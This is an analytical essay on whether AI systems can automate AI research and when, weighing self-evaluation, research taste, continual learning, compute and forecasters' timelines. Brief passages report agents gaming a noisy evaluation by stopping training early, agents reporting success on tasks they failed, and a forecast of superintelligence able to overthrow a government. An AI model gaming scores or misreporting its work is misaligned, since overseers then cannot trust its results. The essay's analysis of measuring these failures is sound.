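Mathematics has the strictest outside check, because in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer verifies that every step follows from what came before. In November 2026 thezvi wrote that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. By this account the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

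A passing remark in a commentator's weekly newsletter is weak evidence for such a major claim. Specialists would have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. Lean can't confirm the first, because it checks the proof against whatever statement it is given.

If the claim is correct, length alone doesn't make these models fail. At a rate of one uncaught error per million lines, the original proof would have contained about 17 errors, and a single error can invalidate a proof. Lean's checker reduces that rate to practically zero. It also makes shortening the proof an ideal job for an agent, which can check that each new version still works and has fewer lines.

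The checker helps less with choosing what to try, because confirming that a step is correct doesn't show whether it will help complete the proof. Anyone searching for a long proof has to decide which partial results are worth proving and when to give up on an approach. A success on this scale would therefore be some evidence that models, or a model and a mathematician together, can judge whether work is worth continuing. The strength of that evidence depends on what Alpoge contributed and how many failed attempts the computing budget allowed.

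An agent may not learn from its score even when the score is clear. In an Epoch AI experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, leading models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

### How much AI research has a score

The argument from self-evaluation therefore applies to open-ended work, but not to long work that something other than the model can score. Its importance depends on how much AI research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined metrics.

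METR expects that some frontier research is cheap to check, such as work on making post-training or inference more efficient. For pre-training, small trial runs can stand in for large ones, but a method's true effect on a frontier model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing. Somebody has to decide beforehand, without a score to go by, whether a gain in the small run will carry over to the large one.

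AI as Normal Technology accepts that companies will make quick progress wherever results are easy to verify, and notes that they already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient. It doubts that this can grow into explosive progress across AI as a whole, because it holds that such progress requires open-ended research. Its experiment didn't test that claim.

A company can also create a score where none exists. If it wants agents to make a model report its mistakes more honestly, it can write an evaluation that measures this and have the agents improve the score. Researchers do this routinely. Designing the evaluation then becomes the open-ended part of the work, and agents can exploit a poor design. In the speedrun, for example, agents tried stopping training the first time a test reached the target score, which can happen by luck when measurements are noisy.

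If AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad, Kirgis and colleagues suggest, companies could use their scores to train agents through reinforcement learning, and the agents might improve quickly at open-ended work. But if the reviewers were merely strict, or shared the agents' blind spots, the agents would learn to write whatever gets past them. A trial in which experts and models both graded a few dozen unpublished papers of mixed quality would show which outcome is more likely. It would cost far less than the six-day experiments, since no agent would have to do any research.

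For everyday tasks, the companies may already have the most useful data. OpenAI has its agents' final messages, and for many tasks it also has a classifier's label for whether the work succeeded. Comparing the two would show how often an agent reports success on a task it failed. This is the share of wrong results accepted, which made the difference between 56% and 91% in the example of 2,000 results. People would still need to check a sample, because the classifier may miss the same errors as the agents.

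## What a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would require

In a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that nobody yet had a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and that everyone in Washington would know if somebody did. He may well be right about a complete one, but that doesn't help anyone tell how close a company has come. Judging that requires a test that somebody could run for each property.

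| Requirement | Possible test | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ability across fields | Specialists in twenty fields set unpublished problems and grade the answers blind against those of the best people | Partly met |
| A remote worker's tools | An agent does a month of office work through an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard | Partly met |
| Weeks of autonomous work | Agents complete 80% of week-long jobs drawn at random from real workplaces | Unmet |
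| Reliable self-evaluation | Agents accept fewer than 5% of their own wrong results | Partly met |
| Research taste | With equal computing, experiments chosen by AI improve models more than those chosen by the best researchers | Unmet |
| Learning on the job | After six months, a manager prefers the AI to a person who has had the same job for six months | Unmet |
| Cooperation among copies | A thousand copies finish a project far sooner than ten, with nobody coordinating them | Partly met |
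| Enough compute | A company can run millions of copies at ten or more times human speed | Partly met |

Amodei's list implies self-evaluation, research taste and learning on the job, though not as separate items. Working alone for weeks requires judging one's own work, and directing experiments better than anyone requires taste. Amodei also counts learning as part of intelligence. The 80% and 5% thresholds are arbitrary, and a company that narrowly missed one would still have something remarkable.

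### Where the models stand

Models' expert ability is very uneven. In *AI #196* of his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis but calls AI's writing remarkably bad. Amodei's definition includes both proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, so a model could meet only part of it. In October 2026, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027. Mowshowitz considered that share far too low in *AI #191*. Even if Claude makes such a discovery, that would be much less than surpassing Nobel winners in most fields.

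A more intelligent model also isn't always more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and mostly kept using the older Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it is a reason to test models on jobs as well as on problems.

Amodei recalled that when Anthropic first released a model that could use a computer, models scored about 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of on-screen computer tasks. By February 2026 they scored 65–70%. He said unreliable computer use was one thing holding back deployment. An agent that gets each task right 70% of the time gets five independent tasks in a row right only 17% of the time.

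The best models reportedly succeed half the time, METR's usual threshold, on checkable tasks that take a person about a week. But OpenAI's agents finish only 35% of real four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. That success rate is too low to trust them with week-long research tasks. Agents come closer to meeting the self-evaluation requirement because they check their work well when they have a log or a score to compare it with, though they judge open-ended research poorly.

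The most direct evidence on research taste comes from METR's October assessment. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, one of its conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated research taste indirectly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) fitted the group's forecasting model to METR's results, and AI's research taste in September 2026 typically came out level with a median researcher's. They inferred this from the speed of progress, so its accuracy depends on their model. That level would also leave AI well short of the best researchers, whom Amodei's geniuses have to beat.

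Agents already cooperate on a small scale. *Import AI 455*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes products in which one agent supervises several others, with some acting as directors, critics or editors and others as engineers. It also discusses an Anthropic project in which a team of agents beat people on a safety research problem. A researcher gave the agents their starting directions, and the methods they found had not yet carried over to a production model. A thousand agents dividing up an unfamiliar problem by themselves would be much stronger evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale.

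### Amodei's case for getting there soon

Amodei thinks that today's methods may supply most of what is missing. His case rests on three premises:

1. Training models with more computing and data will keep making them better.
2. Skill at checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that nobody can check automatically.
3. Models either don't need to learn on the job or will soon be able to.

Amodei has held the premise about scaling since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computing, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and a few methods that keep the calculations stable. Amodei says that pre-training still delivers gains on this pattern and that reinforcement learning (RL) now does too. For example, scores on mathematics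 contests rise log-linearly with training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points.

Log-linear progress is expensive. If each doubling of training adds 5 points, going from 50 to 90 takes eight doublings, or 256 times as much training. The premise therefore depends partly on whether companies can keep multiplying their spending. Amodei doesn't think they have to do so for long. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a country of geniuses was likely if the scaling laws continued for only another year or two.

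Patel prompted this account by pointing out that RL has no publicly known scaling law. He responded to it with an objection loosely based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Patel argued that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need companies to build it special environments for practicing Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing. If models do need them, he said, companies may be scaling the wrong thing.

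Amodei answered by comparing RL to the history of pre-training. As he remembers it, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things it hadn't been specifically trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by a rough linear regression. He thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, and that the environments are meant to add breadth, not to teach every skill individually. He admitted that models need far more data than people do and that he can't fully explain why. He guesses that training does some of what evolution did for the human brain.

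The comparison with GPT-2 shows that building practice environments isn't necessarily a sign of failure, but it gives less reason to expect RL to generalize as well as pre-training did. Text already on the web gave pre-training its breadth with little extra work, whereas someone has to build each RL environment and define success in it.

Amodei himself has some doubt about the tasks in the second premise, for which success is hardest to define. He gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the rest to uncertainty about tasks whose results are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

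Patel thought this doubt showed a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalize, since people get better at both kinds of task. Amodei said he was almost sure because he already saw substantial transfer from one kind to the other. If he is wrong, models will master every task that can be checked but only some of the rest. Patel argued that such models couldn't even automate software engineering, because engineers also write long memos about a project's direction. Amodei considered such memos part of running a company, though he accepted that engineers write design documents.

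Their disagreement about memos is minor, but the doubt behind it deserves a probability above 5%. Much of the work in the definition is hard to check, including writing novels, doing original science and directing experiments. The evidence since February fits partial transfer from checkable tasks to this kind of work at least as well as full transfer. If the reports are right, models advanced in one year from contest problems to one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while their prose stayed poor. Their writing may catch up later. A company could test this by having experts grade stories and research plans from successive models it trained mainly on checkable tasks.

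### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection concerns the third premise. He employs video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he asked when an AI would be able to learn this on the job. For years he had tried to build tools for simpler work, such as finding the best clips in a transcript, and he rated the models' results at perhaps seven out of ten. A human editor who starts at seven improves with feedback, but Patel had found no comparable way to improve a model, so he still hired people.

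Amodei replied that a genius in the datacenter could read all of Patel's past interviews, study the edit history, look at viewers' reactions, and ask Patel and his staff questions. This, he said, would give it the understanding that an editor takes months to build. He pointed to programming, where users rarely complain that a model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because the model gets the context it needs by reading the codebase.

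Patel thought programming was a special case because a codebase is a written record of the job, and most jobs have nothing like it. This is a strong reply, because an editor's sense of when a pause is funny may not be in any file, and the edit history records what changed but not why. Amodei's suggestion that the model ask questions would help, but people often can't explain their own taste until they see a bad example.

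Amodei also said that a model can already learn from its *context*, the text it can take into account at once, and compared a context of a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning. He thought there was a good chance that within a year or two the industry would solve *continual learning*, in which a single model keeps learning from its work. Patel noted that contexts had grown little in the previous two years and that users report worse results with very long ones. Amodei attributed the worse results to companies training models on shorter contexts than they later offer users, and said that lengthening contexts was an engineering problem.

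Suppose an editor hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day. Over about six months, or 125 working days, that is 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. A context roughly twelve times as long as the one Amodei described could therefore hold all of those words, though not the video. To learn from them, the model must also find the relevant remark from March when it makes a cut in August.

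Patel (2026) still held this objection in November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, although he had come to expect superintelligence by 2030. He repeated that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he called it totally wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 can already automate white-collar work.

Patel also asked why, if AI makes AI companies so productive, the company with the best coding model doesn't pull away from its rivals. In February Amodei put the total speedup from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before, and said the advantage had only just begun to matter. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's October figures that AI had raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times its historical rate. If METR is right about the cause, the speedup grew faster than Amodei's account suggested.

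### How many copies a datacenter could run

The computing requirement is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 30% of that capacity. Its model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, with about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹ operations a token. Each copy produces 100 tokens a second. Then

copies = (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ × 100) = 750,000

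A copy of the model generating 100 tokens per second writes about 75 words per second, so it finishes a 500-word page in about seven seconds. A person typing 40 words a minute needs more than twelve minutes, so the copy is about 110 times as fast. If it also generates nine tokens of reasoning for every token on the page, it is about 11 times as fast. These figures are close to the two ends of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed.

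In practice a company would get fewer copies, mostly because of memory. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Companies therefore run many copies together so that one fetch serves all of them. But each copy also needs memory for its own KV cache, a stored record of the text it has read. Amodei said that storing this cache is the main difficulty in offering longer contexts.

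The table uses illustrative figures of 200 gigabytes of memory per chip and 100 kilobytes per token of context. It leaves out the memory needed for the model itself, and its reading times are based on 250 words a minute.

| Context per copy | Time for a person to read it | Copies that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 5 hours | 2,000,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 50 hours | 200,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 12 working weeks | 20,000 |
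| 100 million tokens | 2.4 working years | 2,000 |

The company can run its 750,000 copies if contexts are short, because calculation is then the limit, but only about 20,000 if each copy holds the months of context that Patel's editor would need. Amodei's solution to learning on the job therefore conflicts with his requirement for millions of copies. Engineers can reduce this conflict by compressing the stored records, moving idle ones to cheaper memory, or letting copies that work on the same codebase share one record of it. Continual learning might avoid the conflict if a model could store what it learned in its parameters, but a separately trained version for every job would bring back part of the memory problem.

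The same chips also have to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which is 4% of 750,000. Assuming each chip costs $50,000, including the building around it, 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion. Two million copies with 10 million tokens of context each would need 10 million chips, which would cost $500 billion.

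Amodei told Patel that even a believer wouldn't buy that many in advance, because a company has to reserve datacenters a year or two before it uses them. If it bought enough to support $1 trillion in revenue but earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He was fairly sure that the technology would arrive within a few years but much less sure when the revenue would follow, so Anthropic bought less computing power than his technical forecast alone would justify.

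### Why more copies don't supply judgement

A laboratory with 750,000 copies would have plenty of ideas. Suppose each copy proposes one experiment, one proposal in a thousand is excellent, and the laboratory can run 1,000 of the experiments. If the laboratory's screening keeps every excellent proposal, the number of excellent ideas it tests depends on how many of the other proposals the screening rejects.

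| Share of other proposals that pass | Proposals that pass | Excellent ideas among the 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no screening) | 750,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 75,675 | 10 |
| 1% | 8,243 | 91 |

With the best of these screens, 91,000 copies would propose enough to fill all 1,000 places, so the other 659,000 would add nothing. Better judgement raises the yield 91-fold with the same number of copies.

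The copies could vote on the proposals, but copies of one model tend to share their errors. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better of two experiments, a majority vote picks it 98% of the time. If the judges are copies that always agree, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. And if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right on some type of question, independent voting lowers that to 2%.

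More copies also can't replace speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) distinguishes making one researcher ten times as productive from having a team of ten. Team members have to explain things to each other and wait for each other's results, while the faster researcher gets ten days of work done in one. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much. Copies that run at high speed would provide some of this gain, but only on work they can do well.

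### A system that is superhuman only at AI research

Automating AI R&D may not require all of these properties. A specialist system could choose, run and judge AI experiments better than any person but be no better than an ordinary professional at biology, law or fiction. Its company could let its researchers go and have the system design its own successor. This would be full recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it, but the system would not meet Amodei's criterion of ability across fields. It also might not need millions of copies, since a few thousand with excellent research taste could use all the chips available for experiments.

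The specialist would still need research taste, reliable self-evaluation and the ability to work for weeks. Learning on the job would be less of an obstacle for it than for Patel's editor, because AI researchers record much of what they learn in code, logs and memos. Two of the three requirements marked unmet in late 2026 therefore block the specialist as well as the geniuses.

Clark sets the bar for research taste lower than Amodei's definition does. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from the routine engineering that Anthropic's June essay describes. A system that could do only this work would still improve itself, though more slowly. His evidence includes a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic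 expects a person to need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

That test is scored automatically, and other results Clark gives are less favorable to AI. In spring 2026, agents that adapted small open models to a set of benchmarks scored 25–28%, against 51% for the versions people had made. Clark also notes that nothing had clearly replaced "Move 37", AlphaGo's famous surprise move in a 2016 Go match, as the standard example of AI creativity, and he counts this as weak evidence against creative AI. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later and might be a replacement, depending on how much of the idea was Claude's.

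Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the specialist to turn into a country of geniuses soon, because a company would use it to build better AI of every kind. But to make a model brilliant at biology, the specialist has to know which of two biological research plans is better, and it is only an ordinary biologist. It could pay biologists to grade the plans or wait months for laboratory results, but either would be slow compared with its own work on AI. A researcher at a frontier company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), made the related point that the companies have far less expertise in every other field than in AI. The specialist could avoid the delay if skill at AI research and other checkable work carried over to biology by itself, which is Amodei's second premise.

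### Forecasts and what they forecast

Forecasters who seem to disagree are often predicting when different events will happen. Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first, a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), is roughly the specialist. A company with a SAR would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second, a *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), is closer to Amodei's geniuses. It is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Clark's milestone is an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

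AI safety researcher Paul Christiano forecast superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government, a threshold defined by power instead of skill, as reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

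| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
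| OpenAI | Restated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, supervised by people | Target of March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% for 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
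| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI beyond any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, which the company could miss or claim to have met by a generous standard. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward it. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano assumes none at all. All of them urge companies to pause or slow down, so their forecasts partly describe what they hope to prevent.

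Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to progress from a programming aid to an autonomous researcher, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Participants talked more about their reasons than about dates. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the split, company researchers said they had watched progress from inside and seen past objections fail, but they also noted that convinced believers often leave academia to join the companies. More sceptical participants said companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. The 25 came from 182 people invited, so the sample wasn't random, and the interviews predate almost all the heavy agent use of 2026.

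### What changed after METR's report

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the easiest to follow over time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the project's scenario. By July that had risen to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a faster trend in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year. If time horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

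By August the group was less comfortable with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They used coding uplift and company revenue as alternative guides, and their forecast dates hardly changed.

Their forecasts moved much earlier in November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030, but after METR's report all of the November authors thought 2027 likely. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. A speedup of that size put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although measured capabilities had been behind the scenario in July.

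They checked the new date with several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave a SAR in July or September 2027, Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated histories that fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's judgement about causes. The automation levels are especially doubtful because Anthropic has recorded work that Claude leads under supervision but none that needs no supervision, so the trend has no data at the level a SAR would have to reach. The same limit applies to Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by thezvi, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year.

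Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had failed. Their forecast moved by up to three years after one report, and it could move back. If Anthropic's next few models fall below the new trend line, much of the reason for the change will no longer hold.

Cotra's analysis shows why METR's doubling impressed people so much. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster, effective labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the higher pace, which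 brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the necessary gain in labour to about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, so their answers may be less inflated than they seem when compared with a doubling. If Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more chips, as Tadepalli argues, the necessary gain in labour is much smaller.

Cotra writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also writes that because good ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and grow even faster for progress to accelerate.

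### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Some forecasts give slightly different dates mostly because they define the system differently. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is for a system that works under supervision, while Clark's forecast for the end of that year is for one that needs none, so the earlier date isn't necessarily the bolder one. A company could build the first system in 2028 and the second years later, and both statements could still have been reasonable.

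They explain much less of the difference between 2027 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as beating 90% of professionals, while TED-AI has to beat top experts, so the panel's milestone should come earlier. Yet the panel's median expert dated it more than twenty years after the date by which Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI even odds of arriving. The panel also gave only an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI had arrived before 2100, which makes its forecast even later. The panel answered before METR's report, and some experts may have changed their forecasts since, but Lifland's own forecast for a SAR changed by only about three years, far less than this gap.

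Kokotajlo and Erdil allow a cleaner comparison because they answered the same question in the same month. One gave more than 50% and the other about 20%, and both thought society needs a plan in either case. They are much further apart on how soon AI would take over the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI becomes very good at research, including how far its skills carry over to work that is hard to check and how much it must learn from the physical world.

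Participants interviewed by Field and colleagues described the same limits. Eleven mentioned computing as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the difficulty is recognizing which ideas are good, since models can already produce plenty. A researcher at a frontier company said that once models could rank their own answers, human time would stop limiting progress.

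Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Both would be large advances over the models of November 2026, but he still expects more than a decade to pass before AI can do everyone's job.
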